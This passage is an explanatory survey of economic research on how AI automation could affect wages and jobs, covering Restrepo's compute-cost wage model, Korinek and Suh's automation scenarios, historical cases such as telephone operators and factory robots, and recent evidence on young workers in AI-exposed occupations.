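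Wages also depend on the kind of technical progress. An invention that gets twice as much food from each field helps every worker, because it raises A. One that lets the same chip run twice as many AI copies raises L, which lowers wages if nothing else changes.

Barnett's strongest reason for long-run pessimism is that technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He is surely right, but we can infer little from this about the next century, and he agrees that the limits are far off.

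People may also keep some work because customers want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society might reserve for people even if machines could do it just as well, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. If diners will pay extra for a human cook, she can charge more than it would cost to have an AI do the cooking.

This would take only a small share of people's spending. In the example where output rises 63-fold, human workers originally earned 60% of output, so buyers could give them the same total pay by spending just under 1% of the new output on human work (0.6/63). A rich society might easily spend that much, and experiments can test how much extra buyers will pay. But a few famous performers could receive most of that money, and the owners of land and machines, who would receive most of the income, may not want to spend it on human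 work. Korinek and Suh add that people may give up human judges if AI judges are clearly fairer, and that customers may eventually be unable to tell a robot from a person.

None of these replies depends on comparative advantage. The principle guarantees only that people can gain from trade if they have something of their own to work with. The cook gets ten reports for an hour in which she could have written one, but that hour may still not pay for food and a room, and it may not be worth anyone's while to give her a place in a kitchen.

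## What happens to wages when AI can do all the work?

The cook's pay rose and fell with the cost of renting the AI that could replace her. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, extends this idea to a whole economy in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He asks what happens to pay once AI can do every kind of work and the supply of compute keeps growing.

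### The price of reproducing a person's work

Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each of which people or computers can do. The total amount of work on task i is

Xᵢ = Lᵢ + Qᵢ/αᵢ.

Here Lᵢ is the hours people spend on the task, Qᵢ is the compute used on it, and αᵢ is the compute needed to reproduce one hour of a person's work. If nobody knows how to automate a task, αᵢ is infinite. In this model, AGI means that αᵢ is finite for every task, including physical ones. Every task can then be automated, but doing so may not be worth the cost.

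*Bottleneck work* is work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, because otherwise its price rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. *Supplementary work* can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming extremely expensive. He suggests the arts, hospitality, the courts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

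As compute grows, AI moves into all bottleneck work. Suppose computers write all the software and people grow all the food. Software output rises with compute while the number of farmers stays the same, so food becomes ever more expensive compared with software. Eventually a chip's owner earns more by using it to run a farm than to write another program, and moves it there. Some people may still farm, but the cost of AI sets the price of their work. In Ricardo's example of trade, England and Portugal could each specialise because they were of similar size. A country with vastly more resources than its trading partner ends up making both goods, and AGI is like the larger country.

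Once AI does part of every task, an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. If reproducing that hour takes 50 units of compute, hiring the person has the same effect on output as adding 50 units of compute. People and compute therefore form a single pool. Restrepo assumes *constant returns to scale*, which means that doubling the pool doubles output. When all work is bottleneck work, total output is

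Y = A · (Q + E · H).

Q is the economy's compute, H is the hours people work, E is the compute needed to reproduce one hour of that work, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. If workers have different skills, each group has its own E. The formula uses the task a person can do that would need the most compute, because doing that task saves the most compute.

Before AGI, more computers could make each worker more productive. In this formula compute and labour simply add up, so output is linear in both. The wage is the output from one more hour of work:

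w = A · E.

Since A is also the price of a unit of compute, a person's wage equals the cost of renting the compute that could replace her.

Suppose the compute needed to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work rents for $2. No employer will pay her $2.10, because renting the compute is cheaper. If her employer pays her $1.90, a rival can hire her for slightly more and still save money, so her wage settles at $2. It would fall to $1 if the rent halved and rise to $6 if a surge in demand for compute tripled the rent. Software that did the same work with a quarter of the compute would cut her wage from $2 to 50 cents.

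Supplementary work that stays with people pays less than the compute needed to reproduce it would cost. A hotel receptionist whose work would take $2 of compute to reproduce may keep her job for good, but only if she earns less than $2. Fortune (2026) reported that most human work won't be automated under AGI because it isn't important enough, but Restrepo only raises the possibility that much of today's work may never be automated. In his model, these jobs survive because they pay too little to make automation worthwhile.

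### The level of wages and the labour share

The labour share in this economy is at most

E · H / (Q + E · H).

If human work is worth 100 units of compute and the economy also has 100 units of actual compute, labour receives half of all income. When compute grows to 900 units, labour's share falls to 10%, and at 9,900 units it is 1%. The wage is the same in all three cases, so nearly all the growth goes to the owners of compute.

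Restrepo gives some very rough numbers. A human brain may perform between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, while all the world's computers could manage about 10^21, according to a 2023 estimate. If AI needed as much compute as a brain to do a person's work, doing the work of eight billion people would take between 80,000 and 8 million times that total. Compute that doubled every two years would take 33 to 46 years to reach that level, and only then would labour's share of income have to fall below half. This would happen sooner if AI needed less compute than a brain, and it might need far less. Restrepo also cites an estimate that compute could reach 10^54 operations per second in the very long run, which would leave labour with almost none of the income.

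He also argues that total wages can't be lower than they were before AGI. Suppose one worker in a hundred moves to a zone where nobody uses AGI. With constant returns to scale, this group can produce as much per person as the whole economy did before AGI. But a competitive economy already uses its workers as productively as it can, so moving them can't raise total output. They must therefore have been adding at least as much to output outside the zone, and their wages there reflect that.

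A bookkeeper whose pay falls from $30 to $2 might be no poorer if the things she buys become 15 times cheaper. But the proof covers wages as a whole, so she may lose while plumbers gain. The proof fails if production needs a fixed factor such as land, because the zone would have to outbid AGI for it.

In a version of Restrepo's model where AI also does research, wages keep growing because technology multiplies the value of both compute and human work. Technology improves at a rate equal to the growth rate of compute divided by β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If compute grows 20% a year and β is 2, wages grow 10% a year and output grows 30%, so labour's share of income still tends to zero.

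Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls, long before AI does everything. In the model of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1. With the paper's chosen parameter values, it lowers the wage only if the elasticity is above about 3. At elasticities between 1 and about 3, more AI therefore raises wages but lowers the labour share.

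### When wages rise and then collapse

Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy in which computers do no work, but today's workers already earn more because machines do part of the work. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, by Korinek and Suh, shows how much workers could lose. In its model, tasks differ in complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold, which rises over time. Tasks are complements, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another. When machines take over a task, the economy produces more, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the people who used to do that task now compete for the remaining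 ones, which lowers pay there.

People earn more than machines only while they are scarce, which requires

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ).

Φ is the proportion of tasks that machines can do. If one machine does as much work as one person, K/L is the number of machines per worker. When machines can do 80% of tasks, workers stay scarce if there are more than four machines per worker. That threshold rises to nine machines per worker at 90% and 99 at 99%.

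One of the paper's examples has ten machines per worker and tasks that are hard to substitute for each other. The paper's formula gives the following results, as multiples of the wage and output without automation.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages a lot until machines can do about five-sixths of the tasks. Wages then fall by 85% as machines become able to do a few more percent of the tasks. This brings wages back to where they started, so Restrepo's lower limit holds, but that is little comfort to workers used to higher pay. In the paper's main simulations, which start with machines doing 61% of tasks, the same calculation gives a fall of about 64% from the initial wage.

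These figures hold the number of machines fixed, but higher returns on machines would encourage people to build more of them, which would make workers scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes this as a race between automation and capital accumulation, and notes that wages may fall even if full automation never happens.

Whether wages eventually collapse depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be. One argument for a limit is that the brain can do only so much computation. If there is one, machines will eventually be able to do even the most complex task, and wages will collapse however much people invest. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, wages rise slightly before they collapse. When full automation takes five years, they collapse after about three.

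If there is no limit, some tasks are always left to people, and the speed of automation matters. With the paper's values, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow 2% a year in the long run. Automating 9% a year makes wages grow 18% a year, the fastest possible rate. If automation is faster than that, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows. It is back to 2% when automation reaches 17% a year, and wages collapse when automation exceeds 18%. These values are illustrative, so the pattern is more informative than the exact thresholds.

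Wages can also recover. In another simulation, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but leaves an endless supply of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then start growing again around the ninth year, once there are enough machines to make workers relatively scarce. Resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, can prevent this recovery. If they receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even when automation is slow and human tasks never run out.

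*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how, as full automation approaches, people's total income similarly depends on whether AI makes them more productive at the remaining tasks quickly enough to offset the loss of the others.

How suddenly wages change depends partly on whether compute or algorithms limit AI. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects AI to take over tasks gradually while total wages rise. If compute is plentiful but better algorithms are still needed, a translator might earn a large premium for work that software can't yet do, then lose it the day a new program can. Korinek and Suh find that wages may also diverge, with a shrinking group who can do the hardest tasks earning more and more while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine for the same work.

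### Could superintelligent agents bring people no benefit?

Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, argue that people might gain nothing from AI agents far more capable than themselves. In their model, a fixed sum of money circulates among agents, which may be people, companies or AI systems. Each agent chooses fixed proportions of its money to spend on its own products and on everyone else's. A dollar spent with a given seller always brings the same benefit. Agents care only about their average benefit in the very long run.

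With two agents, trade happens only if it at least doubles what each gets for a dollar. Suppose each spends all its money on the other's products, so each ends up with half the money. If one stops buying while the other continues, it eventually holds all the money. It then has twice as many dollars, so it gains by stopping if each dollar still gets it more than half as much as before.

This condition would rule out Ricardo's trade between England and Portugal. With a year of work, England gets only 1.2 times as much wine by making cloth and trading it as by making the wine itself, and Portugal gets only 1.125 times as much cloth by trading wine for it. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither country should trade. If money piled up in England, English prices would normally rise, Portuguese goods would become relatively cheap, and some of the money would flow back to Portugal. The model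 leaves out this adjustment because it fixes what a dollar buys.

The result about superintelligence comes from a version of the model with two powerful AI agents and two people. Every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI agent than from either person, so the AI agents never buy from people. Money that people spend on AI therefore never returns to them, and they would eventually run out if they kept buying from AI. As a result, people trade only with each other.

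Cai and colleagues make three assumptions here that seem implausible together:

- **AI agents keep the money.** This requires AI to be an independent actor. An owner might spend some of the money on a haircut or a house.
- **People can't cut their prices.** In Restrepo's model, an AI owner will hire anyone who costs less than the compute she saves. People might also own land or power stations that the AI agents need.
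- **Only the distant future matters.** A sick person would have to refuse a cure today because buying it would eventually leave her with less money.

Planned extensions to the model would add different kinds of products, impatience and a growing money supply. For now, the model is a poor guide to whether people should buy from AI. But it does describe a real problem, which is that people can't keep buying from AI unless its owners buy something from them or share the proceeds. People who trade only with each other may get no benefit from AI without being harmed by it. They are in much the same position as Restrepo's workers in the zone without AGI, as long as AI doesn't take the land they live on.

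### What the models leave out

In all of these models, wages fall until everyone who wants work has it, so there is no unemployment. But with a minimum wage of $10 an hour, a bookkeeper who saves her employer only $2 of compute an hour would lose her job. Workers in Restrepo's model can also switch immediately to any other task their skills allow, without a period of unemployment or a move to another city.

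The transition may take a very long time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, people would remain cheaper for decades in work that computer vision can already do. They also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Ordinary processors' performance improved 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. The parallel chips used for AI kept improving for longer, but Thompson and colleagues expect them to reach the same physical limits.

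Physical work needs more than compute. To account for this, Restrepo counts energy as part of Q and assumes that computers can control whatever machinery they need. But if replacing a plumber for an hour takes $2 of compute and a robot that rents for $15, she can earn up to $17, and her pay depends much more on the price of robots than on the price of compute. Restrepo also argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human touch, for instance in an AI therapist who is always available and never tires. Thompson and colleagues doubt that this works for athletes, because people watch sport to see other people struggle and win.

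The models largely leave out who owns the machines. Korinek and Suh model an economy with a single household that does all the work and owns all the capital, so the household gets richer even as its wages collapse. In their example with ten machines per worker, average income rises from 8.6 to 11 as automation rises from 83% to 100%. Someone who owns an average share of the machines receives that gain, but the income of someone who lives on wages alone falls from 6.7 to 1.

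Finally, the models assume that people receive the full value of what their work adds. Thompson and colleagues warn that shareholders of AGI companies could gain enough political power to change this. Workers would also have less leverage to resist. In Restrepo's formula, if labour's share of income has fallen to 1%, a strike by half of all workers reduces output by only 0.5%.

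## What happened to workers displaced by earlier machines?

Machines have been taking over human tasks for more than two centuries, yet most adults still live on pay from work. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) explains this with three effects that partly offset each other.

Displacement lowers demand for workers, while reinstatement and the *productivity effect* raise it. The productivity effect occurs because cheaper production leaves customers with more to spend, so firms hire more people for tasks machines can't do.

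Total pay equals national income multiplied by the labour share. Suppose an economy has an income of $100, of which workers receive $60. Machines take over a tenth of the workers' tasks, and the labour share falls from 60% to 54%. Income would have to rise by about 11% to keep total pay at $60. If it rises by only 5%, pay falls to $56.70. If new tasks then bring the labour share back to 58%, pay rises to $60.90.

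How much money a machine saves therefore matters as much as how many people it replaces. A self-service till that costs almost as much as a cashier replaces the cashier but hardly lowers grocery prices, so it creates little work elsewhere. A much cheaper till would displace the same number of cashiers but leave shoppers with more money to spend on other things.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's analysis of American industries suggests that automation displaced workers faster in the three decades before 2019 than it had earlier, especially in manufacturing. Over the same period, the creation of new tasks for workers slowed, and so did productivity growth. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred the changes in tasks from industry-level data and did not observe them directly, so anything else that changed the labour share could distort the result.

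### Robots in factory towns

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the same two economists studied industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 in 722 American *commuting zones*, areas within which most people both live and work. Some zones specialised in industries that were adopting many robots, such as car making. But a factory might also buy robots because of local conditions, such as a shortage of workers. To reduce the effect of such conditions on the results, the economists used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to predict which American zones would be most exposed.

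One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. Each robot therefore eliminated roughly three jobs nationally. The loss was about twice as large in the robot's own area, because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods. American firms added only about one robot per thousand workers over the period studied, so the national effect was small.

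The comparison between zones is better evidence of local losses than of national losses, because the national figure also depends on a model of trade between zones. But the comparison shows that the productivity effect doesn't always make up for displacement, even after several years.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, telephone companies installed mechanical switches in exchanges that served more than half the country, so callers could dial numbers themselves.

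*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares similar cities that switched to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got them in 1924, but Lowell, ten miles away, did not get them until 1939. The study covers 2,846 cities with up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by 1940. Usually the whole city switched at once.

After a switch, the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80%. Telephone companies hired mostly from this group, and the drop removed nearly 2% of the group's jobs. Because operators often stayed only a few years, the loss may have closed off a first job to as many as 10% to 15% of the women in the worst-affected age groups.

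Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who were already operators from one census to the next. Many women changed their surnames when they married, so the researchers used family trees from a genealogy website to trace them. They compared operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that switched and cities that didn't. Ten years later, operators in cities that switched were eight percentage points less likely to still be operators, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about seven points less likely to have any job, and operators who still worked were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

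Younger women who entered the labour market later did much better. They were as likely to have a job as they would have been without the switch, because growing numbers worked as typists, secretaries and waitresses. Feigenbaum and Gross found no evidence of significantly lower wages, though wage records from the time are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for the women now available. The productivity effect can't explain the recovery, because dial telephones did little to raise productivity.

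But displacement seems to have outweighed reinstatement in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had weakened demand. Reinstatement evidently requires employers who have a use for the workers and can afford to hire them.

### How much of today's work is new?

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) estimate in *New Frontiers* that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. They identified new titles by comparing successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of roughly 30,000 job titles, which the bureau uses to classify written answers on census forms. Additions included airplane designer in 1950 and wind turbine technician in 2010.

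The Bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so the researchers assumed that the share of an occupation's workers doing new work equals the share of its titles that are new. If 74% of professional titles are new, they count 74% of professionals as doing new work. When they checked this method against detailed records from 1940, occupations with more new titles did have more workers in those titles, but less than proportionally, so the 60% is a rough figure.

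The Bureau adds a title to its index once the speciality becomes common enough, so new titles don't show that most people now do things nobody did in 1940. Restaurants, for example, employed people to serve wine long before "sommelier" entered the index in 2010.

Autor and colleagues also compared the text of American patents issued since 1920 with descriptions of occupations to see which inventions lead to new work. They counted a patent as *automation* if it resembled the tasks workers performed, like a mail-sorting machine for mail handlers, and as *augmentation* if it resembled what an occupation produces, like a better solar power system for solar electricians. Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new titles and jobs, while those with more automation patents lost jobs and did not gain new titles.

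New work therefore doesn't automatically appear in the occupation that a machine shrinks. The telephone study fits this, since the new jobs for young women were in offices and restaurants, not at telephone exchanges. So a period with a lot of automation and little augmentation could be much worse for workers than the long-run average suggests. Autor and colleagues find signs of such a shift since 1980, but caution that their measures are too imprecise to settle the matter.

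Many of the new jobs created between 1940 and 1980 were in factories and offices and paid mid-range wages. Since then, most new jobs have been in well-paid professions or low-paid services, and workers without a degree have mainly got the low-paid ones.

### What people lose when a machine takes their job

Goldman Sachs published a study of past automation in September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026), the study found that workers displaced by technology often had a harder time changing jobs and lost more earnings than other people who lost jobs. The bank's economists had reported similar findings in more detail in April.

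According to Fortune (2026), the April report used surveys that followed more than 20,000 Americans through their careers. It identified the occupations in which technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980. People who lost jobs in these occupations took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. Their real earnings also fell by over three percentage points more, mainly because they moved into lower-level jobs.

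Ten years after losing their jobs to machines, workers had real earnings ten percentage points below those of people who had not lost a job, according to WTOP's *Perder tu trabajo a manos de la IA deja otras cicatrices duraderas* (2026). Wilkins's *People Who Lose Their Job to AI Are in for a World* describes the gap as slower earnings growth. If so, the difference in pay is somewhat smaller. For example, if other workers' pay rose 30% and theirs rose 20%, they would earn about 8% less. Because the comparison is with people who kept their jobs, part of the gap comes from job loss itself, whatever the cause.

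Younger workers, graduates and people in cities lost less. Workers who retrained also lost less, though people who choose to retrain might have recovered well anyway. Losing a job to technology during a recession added another three weeks of unemployment and raised the chance of later unemployment by five percentage points. Firms have tended to save automation layoffs for downturns, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*.

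These losses are compatible with Goldman's more reassuring claim, reported in eWeek's *Goldman Sachs*, that disruption from new technology tends to pass within about two years. The unemployment rate can return to normal while the people who lost their jobs earn less for a decade. Similarly, many telephone operators did not adjust even though their cities did.

### Are people like horses?

Horses are the best-known example of workers permanently displaced by machines. American farms had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960, after tractors, lorries and cars had taken over their work. In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief warned that the same could happen to human labour.

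Earlier machines also increased the demand for horses. Goods and passengers travelling by rail still needed horses to get to and from the station. By 1900, decades of evidence showed that steam engines created work for horses, but that evidence was little help in predicting the effect of the petrol engine, which could make the trip to the station too.

The comparison breaks down in several ways, which don't all protect the same thing.

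Unlike horses, people can learn new work. A girl who would have been a telephone operator could learn to type instead. This is the only difference between people and horses that directly protects jobs, and it does so only while people can learn work that machines can't do more cheaply.

Unlike horses, people also own property. When a farmer replaced his horses with a tractor, he kept the savings. Workers who own shares or land can also gain when machines replace labor, but many own little, so this protection is very unequal.

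Unlike the horses that tractors replaced, workers can vote to tax the machines that replace them. They can also demand pensions, retraining or a share of the profits, which may protect their income even if their jobs disappear, provided their votes still influence policy.

Finally, workers are also customers, but a firm can still gain by replacing them. Suppose a car maker saves $50 million a year by replacing 1,000 workers who together spent $500,000 a year on its cars. The company is far better off even if it loses all those sales. If every firm does the same, total spending may fall, but it need not, because the owners can spend the money that workers used to earn.

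### Would people get the new tasks?

Feigenbaum and Gross think their findings apply beyond telephones. Mechanical switches replaced workers outright, and more abruptly than most of today's technologies might, yet local economies still adjusted. But the switches could do only one job, so employers had to hire people to type letters or serve lunch. Human-level AI could also type the letters, though it might not be able to serve lunch.

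Goldman Sachs relies on past job creation in its forecast for AI. It notes that American employers create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million, and argues that creating jobs 5% faster would more than absorb the workers AI displaces. The arithmetic is plausible, since an extra 5% is 1.5 million jobs a year, or 15 million over a decade, about as many as the bank expects AI to displace. But this works only if people fill all the additional jobs. If AI did half of them, job creation would have to speed up by 10%, and if AI did nine-tenths, by 50%. Most of the 30 million are also familiar jobs at growing firms, not new kinds of work, so they are weak evidence of how quickly reinstatement can happen.

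We can't tell from the history of job titles whether people or machines would do the new work. Autor and colleagues could count new tasks only when people did them. They think it quite plausible that automation also created new tasks for machines, but they couldn't measure them. The 60% figure shows that people found a great deal of new work after 1940, but it doesn't measure what share of all new work went to people.

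There are reasons to expect that share to fall. New work usually requires expertise, which people gain through study or practice. In the past, when a technology created a speciality, machines couldn't learn it, so trained people had time to earn a good living from it. If an AI system could learn the speciality, its owner could immediately copy the skill to other systems. New tasks that went to AI from the start wouldn't provide work for displaced people.

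The historical record is therefore good evidence about AI that does some jobs but not others, as is still the case in late 2026. It becomes weaker evidence as AI gets better at learning unfamiliar work, and it would offer little reassurance about AI that could do every new task at lower cost, including physical ones. AI could also spread faster than earlier machines did. AT&T took nearly 60 years to finish automating its exchanges, while AI could reach call centres and the offices that might have hired their staff within the same few years.

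The evidence about workers already in a threatened job applies better to AI, because those workers lost out even when new work was plentiful. A 50-year-old translator may have no better prospects than an older telephone operator had in 1930, whether people or AI do the new tasks.

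## Has AI displaced workers so far?

Four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there is little sign that AI has reduced the total number of jobs. But young people have fallen behind in the occupations where AI can do the most, and economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

There is no official count of the jobs AI has eliminated, so most studies compare occupations. They start with a measure of *AI exposure*, which is how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes how researchers then combine this measure with employment records to see whether exposed occupations have done worse than others.

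Suppose the number of translators falls from 100 to 95 while the number of plumbers rises from 100 to 105. There are then about 10% fewer translators than if their number had grown as fast as the number of plumbers (95/105). This gap is AI's effect only if nothing else affected the two jobs differently. A lot else changed around 2022, so researchers also try to compare occupations that are alike in other ways, such as how sensitive they are to interest rates.

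Even a perfect comparison measures only the gap between occupations. If five people who would have become translators became plumbers instead, the gap would be 10% even though nobody was out of work. If AI reduced employment equally in every occupation, there would be no gap.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

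Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). On the same measure, the gap was 15% a year earlier. The study's first version gave 13%, but that figure came from a regression that adjusted for changes at individual firms, so comparing it with the 19% would exaggerate how fast the gap has grown.

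The 19% doesn't mean that a fifth of these workers lost their jobs. For every 100 young workers in the sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups and 43 were in less exposed jobs. By June 2026 those numbers were about 51 and 47, so the total had fallen by only two. Some of the people in the growing occupations might have taken exposed jobs in better times, and the 19% in effect includes them twice, as missing from one group and as extra in the other. Still, young people's employment shrank slightly while total employment in the sample grew 6%.

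Experienced workers in exposed jobs have no comparable gap. Employment across all ages in the most exposed group grew about 4%, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of widespread displacement.

Employers mostly hired fewer beginners and did not dismiss more of them. The rate at which young people left jobs exposed to AI fell after 2022, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Similarly, the switch to dial telephones closed off operator work as a first job for many young women. Base pay has hardly changed with exposure, though the payroll records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

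The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the AI's help. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over, but not in those where they mostly use AI as a helper. An occupation one standard deviation higher in how much users hand tasks over had employment growth about ten percentage points lower for ages 22 to 25.

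Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which is most of what beginners have to offer, but not the knowledge that comes from years of practice. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but this is weak evidence because the link is no longer statistically significant once they account for each occupation's share of graduates.

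Other studies find a similar pattern among the young. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France fell more in exposed occupations, while fewer contracts ended. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that employment of South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those losses were in industries with high AI exposure. People in their 50s gained 173,000 jobs in the same industries. South Korea's young population is shrinking, which lowers youth employment regardless of AI, but that alone wouldn't explain why nearly all the losses were in exposed industries.

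Unemployment data are less worrying. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined an official monthly survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. New graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result was the same when the count included people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a shop instead isn't counted as a programmer or as unemployed.

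Anthropic's March 2026 report also found an effect only among young workers. According to the website State of AI, the report called this result "barely statistically significant".

### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. They tested several other explanations by comparing the most exposed group of occupations with the least exposed, among firms in the data since 2018. The table gives the difference in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25.

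| Adjusted for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of graduates | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

**Interest rates.** American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and firms tend to hire less when they expect borrowing to cost more. This could explain the gap only if exposed occupations were unusually sensitive to interest rates, and they seem to be less sensitive than others. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but has little AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly captures effects on the production of goods, so it may miss some of the effect of higher rates on office jobs.

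**Remote work.** Beginners may learn less when their colleagues are at home, so firms with remote staff may prefer experienced people. Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of hires who were young. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't easily do from home, including exposed ones such as bank teller and receptionist. But remote work may still be part of the explanation, since Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was related to how far an occupation allows remote work.

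*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Sabet and colleagues, 2026) raises an objection to blaming AI for the decline in these jobs. In the payroll data, exposed jobs gained about 13 points relative to unexposed ones by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that fall only undid the pandemic boom, and by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, exposed jobs were roughly back to their 2018 and 2019 level. If they had merely been returning to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but they lost another 17 points. AI may therefore help explain why the decline continued, though not why it began.

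**Education.** Accounting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and the remaining gap is only weakly significant. If AI is best at what universities teach, this adjustment hides part of its effect on jobs. But if graduates are struggling for another reason, such as the pandemic's disruption to their studies, the smaller gap is closer to the truth. The AI explanation is supported by the fact that the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates, where it extends to workers up to the age of 30.

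The payroll figures also probably don't apply to the whole country. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed jobs. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13% in the payroll data but only 2% in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the margin of error for the survey estimate includes zero. Both sources show similar gaps, above 20%, in professional, information and financial services, but their figures differ for education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain some of the difference, but the national gap is probably well below 19%.

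AI seems to be the most likely single reason the decline in white-collar industries has lasted so long, but nobody has shown how much of the decline it caused. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their study, that they can't yet answer the question definitively.

### Do firms that use AI employ fewer people?

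If AI is replacing young workers, we would expect firms that use it to hire fewer of them. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of each worker's pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, before and after ChatGPT's release.

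Two years after the release, there was no average difference in earnings or hours, and the estimates ruled out an effect larger than 2%. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had declined in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut back on young workers any more than other workplaces had. This is the strongest evidence that AI did not cause the early decline.

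The survey suggests why so little changed. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Some also took on entirely new tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote. About 8% of users did so at workplaces that did not promote chatbots, compared with about 17% at workplaces that did.

Freelancers, who sell one task at a time, have less protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of an online labour platform in which writing jobs fell 2% and writers' monthly earnings fell 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. It also cites a study in which demand for freelance writing and translation dropped sharply while demand for machine-learning programming rose 24%.

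A newer and much larger study by Bharat Chandar and Bouke Klein Teeselink analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries between January 2021 and March 2026. Kishan (2026), in *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles*, reports that the study found companies that adopted AI added more jobs overall than companies that did not. At the companies that adopted AI, senior employment rose 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell 3%.

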